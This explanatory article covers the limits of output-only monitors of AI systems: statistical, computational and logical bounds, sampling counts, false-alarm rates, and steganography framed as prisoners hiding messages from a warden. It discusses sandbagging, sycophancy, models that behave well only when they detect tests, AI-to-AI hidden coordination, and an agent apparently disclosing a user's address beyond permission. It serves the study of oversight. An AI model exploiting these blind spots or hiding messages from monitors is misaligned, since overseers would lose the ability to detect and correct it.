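# When honest and harmful AI outputs are indistinguishable from the text alone

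## What does it mean for honest and harmful outputs to be indistinguishable?

An honest output and a harmful output are indistinguishable when a reader can't tell from the text which is which. Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant runs on a language model and has access to many customers' records. A customer asks which delivery address the shop has on file, and the assistant replies, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." The reply is correct if this customer lives at 14 Mill Lane, but if a different customer lives there, the same sentence discloses that person's home address to a stranger.

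Companies that run such systems often have a monitor, either a person or a second program, read each reply and decide whether to release it to the user. An output-only monitor sees only the delivered text. It has no access to logs or the model's internal computation, and it doesn't know the source. In the address case, it can't tell whose address this is, because that information is in the shop's database. The owner of the address is a hidden variable, meaning a fact that makes an output honest or harmful but does not appear in it. Whether an output is a lie, a leak, copied work, secret coordination between AI systems or help for an attacker can also depend on a hidden variable.

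### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

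*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model's scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The number τ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A lower temperature favours the leader and a higher one evens out the field: by the formula, "cat" gets about 0.86 at τ = 0.5 and 0.50 at τ = 2. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own scores.)

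The software draws each token at random, weighted by its probability. In one common method, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes, a pseudorandom generator supplies a number between 0 and 1 for each token. The generator is a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. The software lays the three probabilities end to end, so that "cat" covers 0 to 0.659, "ball" covers 0.659 to 0.901, and "car" covers the rest. If the number is 0.30, the software picks "cat", and if it is 0.70, it picks "ball". The same seed with the same probabilities therefore gives the same text. In practice, though, the probabilities vary slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on four kinds of chip and found that it can reorder tokens with mid-range probabilities, and so change which one the software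 draws.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The system's output law in a given situation is the set of possible replies, each with its probability, and the user receives one reply drawn from it. That reply does not include the random seed, the probabilities of the tokens that were not chosen, or the instructions the operator placed before the user's question. The address "14 Mill Lane" consists of the same tokens whether the model copied it from the right record, copied it from the wrong one, or made up an address that happens to exist.

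### What a monitor can check

Some harms are easy to stop because they are actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a monitor that observes every action of a running program, can halt any of them, and has a fixed list of forbidden ones. This monitor makes no mistakes because it stops the program if and only if the next action is on the list. But when the violation is the delivery of a string, the monitor must determine before release whether the string belongs to the forbidden set, and for some sets no algorithm can do that in every case.

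Nobody could write a list of forbidden strings that handles the address correctly, because "14 Mill Lane" would belong on the list for one customer and not for the next. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* does allow one solution. If the harm is a later act by whoever receives the text, a monitor that observes the act can stop it instead of blocking the text.

### Four kinds of hidden variable

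The text may not show the intent or cause behind an output. A model that calls a true statement false may be mistaken or lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its examples from a dataset called Liars' Bench. In one part of the dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The reply contains only the wrong answer. The instruction is in the operator's prompt, and the right answers come from other conversations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test across seven kinds of lie in which every detector failed most when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone.

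An output's origin is where its content came from, which the text may not show. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a 2025 incident in which Meta's assistant gave a private person's phone number to a user who had asked for a train company's contact details. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case from Spain. Over three months, an engineer received at least eight calls or messages meant for pharmacies and other businesses because two chatbots had given customers the engineer's number. A phone number alone doesn't show whose it is, though checking a source outside the text, such as a directory, might have exposed the error.

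Whether other outputs are harmful depends on who receives them. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that the same personal detail may be fine to share with a close friend and risky to disclose to a manager.

In the last kind, the harm comes from combining an output with others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which a user splits up a harmful task. The user gives the hard but innocent parts to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weak one, then combines the results into something neither model produces alone. A monitor on the capable model receives only innocent questions and sound answers.

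These kinds overlap. The leaked address involves both origin (which record it came from) and recipient (who asked). Anyone trying to catch the harmful case needs to know where the missing fact is kept. An account system holds the recipient's identity, a data record may hold the origin, and a different company may hold the other half of a combination. Intent is the hardest to locate, since the best evidence for it may be in the model's internal states or in its behaviour on other occasions.

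### Same string, same law, or a difference too hard to compute

"Indistinguishable" can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that an honest and a harmful system can both produce the same string, which is nearly always true. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states that, for any text delivered to a customer, some compliant system and some system that leaks other customers' data would both produce it. A monitor may still do well, because one system may produce the string far more often than the other. Suppose the shop delivers almost only within Leeds, and the assistant tells a customer that the address on file is in Lisbon. There could be an innocent explanation, but the Lisbon address makes a leak more likely.

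A stronger condition is that the two systems have the same output distribution, so that each possible reply is as probable from one as from the other. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. If 1% of correct replies and 40% of leaks contain an address outside Leeds, and the distributions differ in no other way, the TV is 0.39. TV ranges from 0, where no test can tell the distributions apart, to 1, where a perfect test exists.

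Xu constructed a case where the total variation distance (TV) is exactly 0. A user asks for a personal detail, such as an address, that has four interchangeable possible values. The experimenter draws two of them at random and tosses a fair coin to decide which is the user's and which is someone else's. A correct reply states the user's value, and a leak states the other. Because of the coin toss, each value appears as often in leaks as in correct replies. Nine language models acting as monitors scored at chance, and Xu proves that any monitor, however capable, would do the same.

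Cryptography uses a condition between these two, in which the distributions differ but no feasible computation can tell them apart. Every efficient test must output "yes" almost equally often on both distributions. The difference has to shrink faster than one over any polynomial in a security parameter, usually the length of the key or input. Such distributions can still be very far apart. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost 1. A computer with unlimited time could tell them apart by listing every string the generator can produce and checking against the list. Nobody can carry out 2^128 steps, and nobody knows a shortcut for well-designed generators, though it is assumed rather than proved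 that none exists.

When honest and harmful outputs have identical probability distributions, a better monitor or a faster computer doesn't help, and only evidence from outside the text can. If the distributions differ but are computationally hard to tell apart, the secret key makes it easy to distinguish them, and a new algorithm might too.

### One output and many outputs

If an honest system and a harmful one have identical output distributions and their replies are independent, a monitor learns no more from a thousand replies than from one, but if the distributions differ slightly, evidence accumulates with each reply. Suppose an honest model gets 2% of test questions wrong and a model that deliberately underperforms gets 10% wrong. One wrong answer is weak evidence, but over a thousand questions the counts will be near 20 and 100. The number of runs needed to distinguish the systems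 grows with the inverse square of the difference, as Xu shows for repeated runs of a system, so halving the difference requires about four times as many runs.

Knowledge about the system as a whole does not show whether a particular wrong answer was deliberate. An examiner who has counted 100 wrong answers has good reason to suspect the model but still cannot say which of the 100 were deliberate.

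Comparing outputs can also reveal an error that no single output shows. Suppose the shop's assistant tells each of two customers, in separate conversations, that the customer's address is 14 Mill Lane. Either reply would look plausible on its own. Unless the two customers share a home, at least one reply is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

### How to measure a monitor's errors

A false positive is an honest output that the monitor blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it releases. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 replies from the shop's assistant, and 100 of them are leaks.

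| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 leaks | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| 900 correct replies | 90 (false positives) | 810 |

The monitor catches 80% of the leaks and passes 90% of the correct replies, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 85%. Its plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%. A monitor that released everything would have a higher plain accuracy, 90%, because only 10% of replies are leaks, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect how rare leaks are. With 100 leaks among 100,000 replies, the same monitor would still score 85%, but it would block 9,990 correct replies to catch 80 leaks.

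Two monitors can also make opposite errors and both score about as well as guessing. When "cannot verify" was an allowed answer on Xu's undecidable cases, the small model Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the correct replies.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and the operator picks a threshold above which to block. AUROC measures such a detector without fixing the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random honest one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful output scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The threshold still matters in use. In this example, blocking everything above 0.5 gives a balanced accuracy of 67%, while blocking everything above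 0.35 gives 83%. When honest and harmful outputs have identical distributions, the AUROC is 0.5 for any detector.

### What counts as harmful

All these measures require someone to have labelled each output correctly. Here, an output is harmful if, given the value of the hidden variable, it breaks a legitimate rule or expectation of its situation or helps someone do damage. For personal information, the most developed account is contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by the norms of its setting. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists what has to be specified: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which sharing is allowed. Sharing a postal address may be appropriate when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated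 exchanges in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with others who had no right to it.

Sometimes the facts are largely known, but people still dispute whether an output was harmful. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that Muse agreed on a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge, in the kind of message sellers send every day. Robb had entered the address as the pickup point but denies allowing Muse to pass it on to buyers, according to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. A Meta executive replied that in similar complaints the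 company had repeatedly found Muse following users' direct instructions. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Even a complete log might not settle this, since people can disagree about whether filling in a pickup field amounts to consent. *Say Something Else* notes that such disagreement over privacy violations is common.

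Role-play raises the same problem for lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test where a model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the fictional President that everything was secure and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. Under the benchmark's rules, that reply is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, and compare it to an actor or a novelist, whose audience knows that the words are fiction. On the same transcripts, a detector that doesn't flag role-play as deception will have false negatives under the benchmark's labels but not under Smith and colleagues' interpretation.

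## What can a monitor that reads only outputs provably not catch?

Researchers have proved three kinds of limits on what an output-only monitor can catch. The statistical limit is that the text may not contain the information the monitor needs. This applies to every monitor, regardless of its method or speed, and only further evidence can overcome it. The computational limit is that the information may take too long to extract, which affects monitors that have to finish in a reasonable time. The logical limit is that there may be no algorithm that extracts the information in every case. This applies to every computer program, but it only rules out a monitor that never makes a mistake.

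### The statistical limit on a single output

An honest system's replies follow a probability distribution P, and a harmful system's replies follow a distribution Q. For a set A of possible replies, P(A) is the probability that the honest system's reply falls in A, and Q(A) is the same probability for the harmful system. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A. No monitor that reads one output can have a balanced accuracy above 1/2 + TV/2.

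To prove this, let A be the set of replies that the monitor releases. The monitor passes a share P(A) of honest replies and catches a share 1 − Q(A) of harmful ones. Its score is the average of the two, 1/2 + (P(A) − Q(A))/2, which is at most 1/2 + TV/2 because P(A) − Q(A) is at most TV. A monitor may also decide some replies at random, but its score is then an average of the scores of monitors that don't, so it can't exceed that ceiling either. The monitor that reaches the ceiling releases a reply exactly when it is more probable under P than under Q, a rule called the likelihood-ratio test. The inequality is classical, as Xu acknowledges when applying it to language models.

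In the Leeds example, where the TV was 0.39, the ceiling is 69.5%. A monitor that blocks every address outside Leeds catches 40% of the leaks and passes 99% of the correct replies, which averages to exactly 69.5%, so a more intelligent monitor reading the same reply can't do better. At a TV of 0.05 the ceiling is 52.5%, and at 0 it is 50%, the same as guessing.

A similar bound holds for detectors that give scores. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives it for the problem of telling AI-written text from human text, though it applies to any two output laws. At every threshold, the share of harmful outputs caught exceeds the share of honest outputs blocked by at most TV. Averaging over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

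AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text is 0.05, a detector that reads only the text can reach an AUROC of at most 0.549. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Practical uses can require a higher TV, such as a plagiarism checker that must catch 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human writers, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

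The same paper argues, but does not prove, that detection will get harder as language models imitate people better. The argument assumes that the total variation distance between human and AI text falls as models improve, and nobody can measure that distance well from a finite sample of real writing. The supporting experiments used outputs of the early model GPT-2 and small networks trained on artificial text.

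### How many outputs it takes

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Unless human and AI posts have identical distributions, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n posts grows with n and approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of posts needed to tell them apart is on the order of 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so a TV of 0.05 requires about 400 posts.

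Suppose an honest system opens 50% of its replies with a greeting, a harmful one opens 55% that way, and the two are otherwise alike. The total variation distance between their replies is 0.05. Over 400 replies, the expected numbers of greetings are 200 and 220, and chance typically moves each count by about 10. A monitor that flags a system when the count exceeds 210 is right about 84% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it needs about 1,100 replies.

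The number of samples needed also depends on how the difference between the two sources is spread across their outputs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) compares a source that never shows some sign with one that shows it with probability ε. The total variation distance (TV) between them is ε, but telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². If 5% of a harmful system's replies contain a phrase that an honest system never uses, one occurrence is enough to identify the harmful system. The chance of seeing at least one is 64% in 20 replies and 95% in 59.

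When harmful systems are rarer, a monitor needs more replies only if the honest systems are the ones that use the telltale phrase. Suppose that one system in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor should make a tenth as many errors as it would by calling every system honest. If only the harmful systems use the phrase, in 5% of their replies, 45 replies are enough, and that number doesn't rise as harmful systems get rarer. If only the honest systems use it, at the same rate, the monitor needs 180, because after 45 replies most of the systems that haven't used the phrase are still honest ones.

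All these counts assume the replies are independent and come from the same system behaving in the same way. A system that misbehaves only occasionally is much harder to catch. If the shop's assistant leaks in 1% of its replies, and leaks differ from correct replies by a TV of 0.05, its overall output distribution differs from an honest assistant's by a TV of only 0.0005. If that difference is spread evenly, as in the greetings, a monitor would need on the order of 4 million replies to detect that the assistant leaks at all. The counts also assume that the distribution of an honest system's replies is known. Xu notes that if the monitor has to estimate this distribution too, the number of replies needed rises further with the variety of possible replies.

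If honest and harmful outputs have the same probability distribution, a monitor that reads only outputs cannot tell them apart, however many it reads. Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies this to whole models in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Developers test a model in a finite set of situations, and two models with different aims may behave with the same probabilities in all of them but differ elsewhere. This could happen with a model that recognises tests, since it can behave well whenever it detects one.

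To show that such a model is easy to make, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with ordinary supervised training. The fine-tuned model complied fully when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. This proves that such models can exist but doesn't show how common they are. Testing is still useful because it can expose a violation when one occurs and support claims about the situations it covers.

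### Rare harms and false alarms

A monitor needs the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, to calculate how likely a particular output is to be harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output is harmful after the monitor reads it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability under the harmful distribution to its probability under the honest one. When the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0, that ratio is 1 for every output, so reading the output doesn't change the odds. If one reply in 1,000 is a leak, the chance that a particular reply is a leak is still 1 in 1,000 after the best possible monitor has read it.

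A small total variation distance between the distributions of leaks and correct replies changes this very little. At a distance of 0.05, the best possible monitor might catch 52.5% of leaks and block 47.5% of correct replies. A blocked reply would then have a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of being a leak.

When harm is rare enough, even a good monitor's alerts are mostly false. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that look for rogue behaviour by AI agents, on a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the innocent ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates. A second monitor, which matched fixed patterns, caught 86% of rogue cases but flagged 78% of innocent ones. Only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, barely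 above the 8.1% that picking cases at random would give.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets what it calls lenient requirements for a monitor that must predict an agent's unethical action before it happens. The monitor may miss at most 25% of harmful cases, and at least 70% of its alerts must be correct when 8% of all cases are harmful. A monitor that catches 75% of harmful cases can therefore wrongly flag at most 2.8% of harmless ones, and a monitor that catches every harmful case can wrongly flag at most 3.7%. A monitor can meet both requirements only where the TV is at least 0.72. None of the tested models balanced the two kinds of error well enough for reliable use. This result alone doesn't show whether the models judged poorly or the early part of an agent's record held too little evidence.

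### Rules that compare two runs

For some rules, no single trace, meaning the record of one run of a system, can prove a breach. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of a rule where one trace is enough, which is that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. Any trace that shows a read followed by a write proves a breach. Noninterference, however, is a confidentiality rule that requires comparing two runs. Under this rule, commands from users with a high security clearance must have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. To check a run, we need a second run with the secret commands removed. If the low-clearance user sees something different in the second run, information has leaked.

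The shop's rule has the same structure. A reply to one customer must not depend on another customer's record. To show a breach, an examiner would run the same request twice, changing only the other customer's record in between, and find that the reply changed. A single reply can't show a breach, because a compliant system and a leaking one could both have produced it.

Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. If two finite traces are always enough to prove a breach, the rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty. Others need more traces. For example, if a system splits a secret into five shares and must never give out all of them, proving a breach takes up to five traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that a monitor for such rules therefore has to compare traces and can't analyse them in isolation.

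Xu points out that several worries about AI systems depend on what a model would do under different conditions. A model is sandbagging if it would do better on the same task when it had no reason to hold back. A model is sycophantic if its answer would change with the user's stated opinion. An assistant that agrees with a user's claim may be reporting the truth or flattering the user. In one experiment, Xu kept only exchanges where the verdict matched the user's opinion, so that honest and sycophantic assistants left identical transcripts. Seven language models acting as monitors scored an average of 49.6% at telling the two apart.

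The need for two traces is a weaker limit than a TV of 0, and Xu warns against confusing them. When two traces are needed, one transcript never proves a breach, but it may still be evidence of one, as with the Lisbon address.

### What monitors miss even when the evidence is there

A monitor that scores 60% may be close to the best possible for its input, or it may be failing to use most of the evidence. Xu measures this with the oversight gap, which is the ceiling, 1/2 + TV/2, minus the monitor's balanced accuracy. Calculating the gap requires knowing the exact TV, so Xu built leaks whose visibility could be set in advance.

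Xu started with the construction that uses four interchangeable values and a coin toss, where the TV is 0. Xu then made a chosen share of the leaks conspicuous by taking the leaked value from a different kind of field, as in "your delivery address is O+". No value belonged to two fields, so the TV equalled the share of conspicuous leaks. The test covered 40 kinds of personal information and nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

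At a TV of 0, no monitor could beat chance, and the models scored at chance, so the oversight gap was zero to within sampling error. Longer transcripts did not help. In a related test with seven models, Xu put the same kind of undecidable reply into sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. The models also scored near chance on leaks that Xu produced with a real bug in a production server. The server stored work from earlier requests for reuse, and the bug could make it treat one customer's request as another's and return the wrong stored value.

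When the total variation distance (TV) was 1, every leak was a value of the wrong kind for its field. A 20-line program that checked each value against a list of the field's possible values scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, so all nine scored 30 to 49 points below the program. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Several of the strongest models gave the same verdict almost every time.

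Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value matched the type of field requested. Across seven of the models, mean accuracy at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. At a TV of 0, the mean stayed near chance, at 50.3% without the instruction and 49.2% with it. The models could evidently recognise a blood group given in place of an address, and most of the shortfall at a TV of 1 came from not checking for such mismatches. The remaining 16 points have no established explanation.

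A monitor can also fall short because it lacks a fact about the two output distributions. Xu tested this by making every leak in a given field show the same one of four plausible values. Anyone who knew which value could catch every leak. General knowledge about addresses doesn't reveal it, and the models scored at chance.

| How the leaked value was chosen | TV | Ceiling for any monitor | Ceiling with general knowledge only | Mean of the models |
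|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable with the correct one | 0 | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| Always one particular, plausible value | 1 | 100% | 50% | 49.8% |
| A value of the wrong kind | 1 | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

Each row has a different remedy. The first needs evidence from outside the text, such as the customer's record or a second run, which Xu also tried successfully. The second needs knowledge of how leaks arise in this system. The third needs only a better instruction or a short program.

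The 60.9% result is specific to these models and one wording of the task. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, and adding a single instruction changed the result by 25 points. The 50% limit at a TV of 0 follows from the theorem, so it will hold for future models too.

It is easy to mistake a nonzero TV for 0. In the first version of the benchmark, Xu wrote each pair of values by hand, and two leading language models judged all 40 pairs impossible to tell apart from one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had an order, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values without reading the question. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. In the final version, the coin toss makes judging plausibility unnecessary.

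"Cannot verify" is the right response when the evidence can't decide a case, but the models chose it on only 12.6% of Xu's undecidable cases.

### The computational limit

Where the total variation distance (TV) between honest and harmful outputs is large, an accurate monitor exists in principle but may take impractically long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside a language model and inspect its prompts or its outputs. Its theorem on outputs states that for any language model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful under some measure of harm, and that no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem covers even efficient filters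 that run for longer than the model they check.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a large, fixed number of steps, and using many computers at once doesn't shorten the work. In the original candidate, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else is believed to need every step. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on assumptions like these, but nobody has proved them. Quantum computers would break the 1996 candidate, but newer candidates rely on a different mathematical problem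 that may resist them.

The theorem for filters that inspect prompts is weaker and covers only filters that run much faster than the model. Some models respond to harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues consider this speed gap realistic because companies keep their filters small to save time and money. Llama Guard 4, a widely available filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might protect. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result covers every efficient filter, whatever its speed relative to the model, and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

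The theorem on outputs shows only that some model defeats every efficient filter, and the model in the proof is artificial. The measure of harm is also unusual. It represents what eventually happens in the world, neither the model nor the filter can consult it, and evaluating it can take far longer than running either. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. They have in mind harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. The theorem doesn't apply to the leaked address, because anyone with access to the shop's database can check it immediately.

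The authors conclude from these results that external filters can't make AI systems safe and that auditors need access to a model's internals, such as its weights. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but they don't show how often a filter fails on the models that companies run.

### The logical limit

Some policies are impossible for any algorithm to enforce, even with unlimited time and a text that contains all the relevant information. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a language model that writes computer programs and a provider that wants to block the malicious ones. A program's text and input together determine everything it will do. Yet by Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the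 property or none do.

A guard that could always tell whether a program will delete the user's files would solve the halting problem. For any harmless calculation, we can write a program that carries it out and then deletes the files. This program deletes the files if and only if the calculation finishes, so the guard's verdict would reveal whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this in every case.

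*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) identifies exactly which policies a guard can enforce perfectly. In the paper's model, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict, and it is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given string is forbidden. The theorem states that if a language model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

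An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a certain string is forbidden. The model can produce every string, so searching all prompts and random seeds will eventually find a prompt that yields this one. The guard's verdict on that prompt and string gives the answer, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

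If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of exceptions would make it exact, and by the theorem no exact guard exists. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs. A guard that makes random choices still errs with probability at least one half on some output.

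A small change to a policy can make it decidable or undecidable. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, even if the rule considers some of the surrounding words. A ban on all false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it becomes decidable if the statements involve only addition. A ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is also undecidable, but if it covers only the first million steps, a guard can run the program for that many steps and check for harmful actions.

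A monitor can stop harm by watching a program run, even when it could not have predicted that harm by reading the code. In the file-deletion example, the exact monitor described earlier lets the calculation run and steps in only if it finishes, stopping the program just before it deletes the files. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor exists whenever some algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden, and a simple list of harmful actions meets that condition. The result holds only if the monitor sees every action and can stop each one in time.

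These theorems concern policies that depend on the string alone, so they don't explain the leaked address, where the difficulty is missing information.

We can also infer little about everyday performance from these results. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. Any finite set is decidable, because a table could in principle list the verdict for each member. That table would be far too large to build, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem leaves open whether a compact, exact guard exists for a particular model and policy. Glukhov and colleagues make the same concession, but add that the long struggle to detect malware shows how hard the problem remains on real computers.

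Amer and colleagues stress that their result implies nothing about a guard's average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small error rate, such as one in a million, some finite list of strings accounts for all but that fraction of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted strings on the list never releases a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one at most once in a million outputs. Such a guard exists even for undecidable policies, but no general procedure can build one for every list, because someone has to know which strings on the list are permitted.

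A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker searches for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from an attacker, the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and the minimum damage such an output does. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else.

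## Can a message with hidden content be told from an ordinary one?

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody notices it. Encryption, by contrast, protects a message's content but leaves it obvious that there is something to protect.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the detection problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape and can communicate only through letters that the warden reads. The warden delivers any letter that seems innocent, but will cut off all contact if one shows any sign of a hidden message. An encrypted letter would give the prisoners away, so they need letters that read like small talk and still convey the plan. A monitor that sees only an AI system's output is in the warden's position. Alice is the AI system that wrote the text, and Bob may be another AI system, a person,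 or the same system later in its work.

### How different the letters have to be

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a choice between two probability distributions. Let P(c) be the probability that Alice sends letter c when she writes innocently, and Q(c) the probability when she hides something. The relative entropy between the two is

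D = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)),

summed over all the letters she might send. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and base-2 logarithms, which Cachin uses, give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is 0.

Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy into a limit on detection. The total variation distance (TV) is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy in nats. If D is 0.02 nats, the TV is at most 0.1, so no warden who reads a single letter can have a balanced accuracy above 55%.

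Suppose Alice signs off with "love" or "yours" equally often when her letters contain no hidden message, but uses "love" 60% of the time when they do, and the letters are otherwise the same. Then the relative entropy D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204 nats. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the total variation distance to at most about 0.101, which is very close to the true value of 0.1.

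Cachin also showed that a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner misses at least a share e^(−D) of the letters with hidden content, which is 98% when the relative entropy D is 0.02 nats. Relative entropies add up over independent letters. After 100 letters the total is 2 nats, and the warden may miss as few as 13.5% of prisoners who hide something in every letter.

These limits depend on P accurately describing innocent letters. Cachin points out that a well-encrypted message looks like random bits, so it would be perfectly secure among people who normally exchange random bits, but no warden would let prisoners do that.

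### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's limits hold even for a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proposed a weaker requirement, that no efficient warden can tell a text with a hidden message from an innocent one. In their definition, the warden submits secret messages to a machine. The machine either hides each one in a text, or ignores it and returns an innocent text of the same length. The warden can sample innocent texts freely and knows the hiding method and the conversation so far, but not the key that Alice and Bob share.

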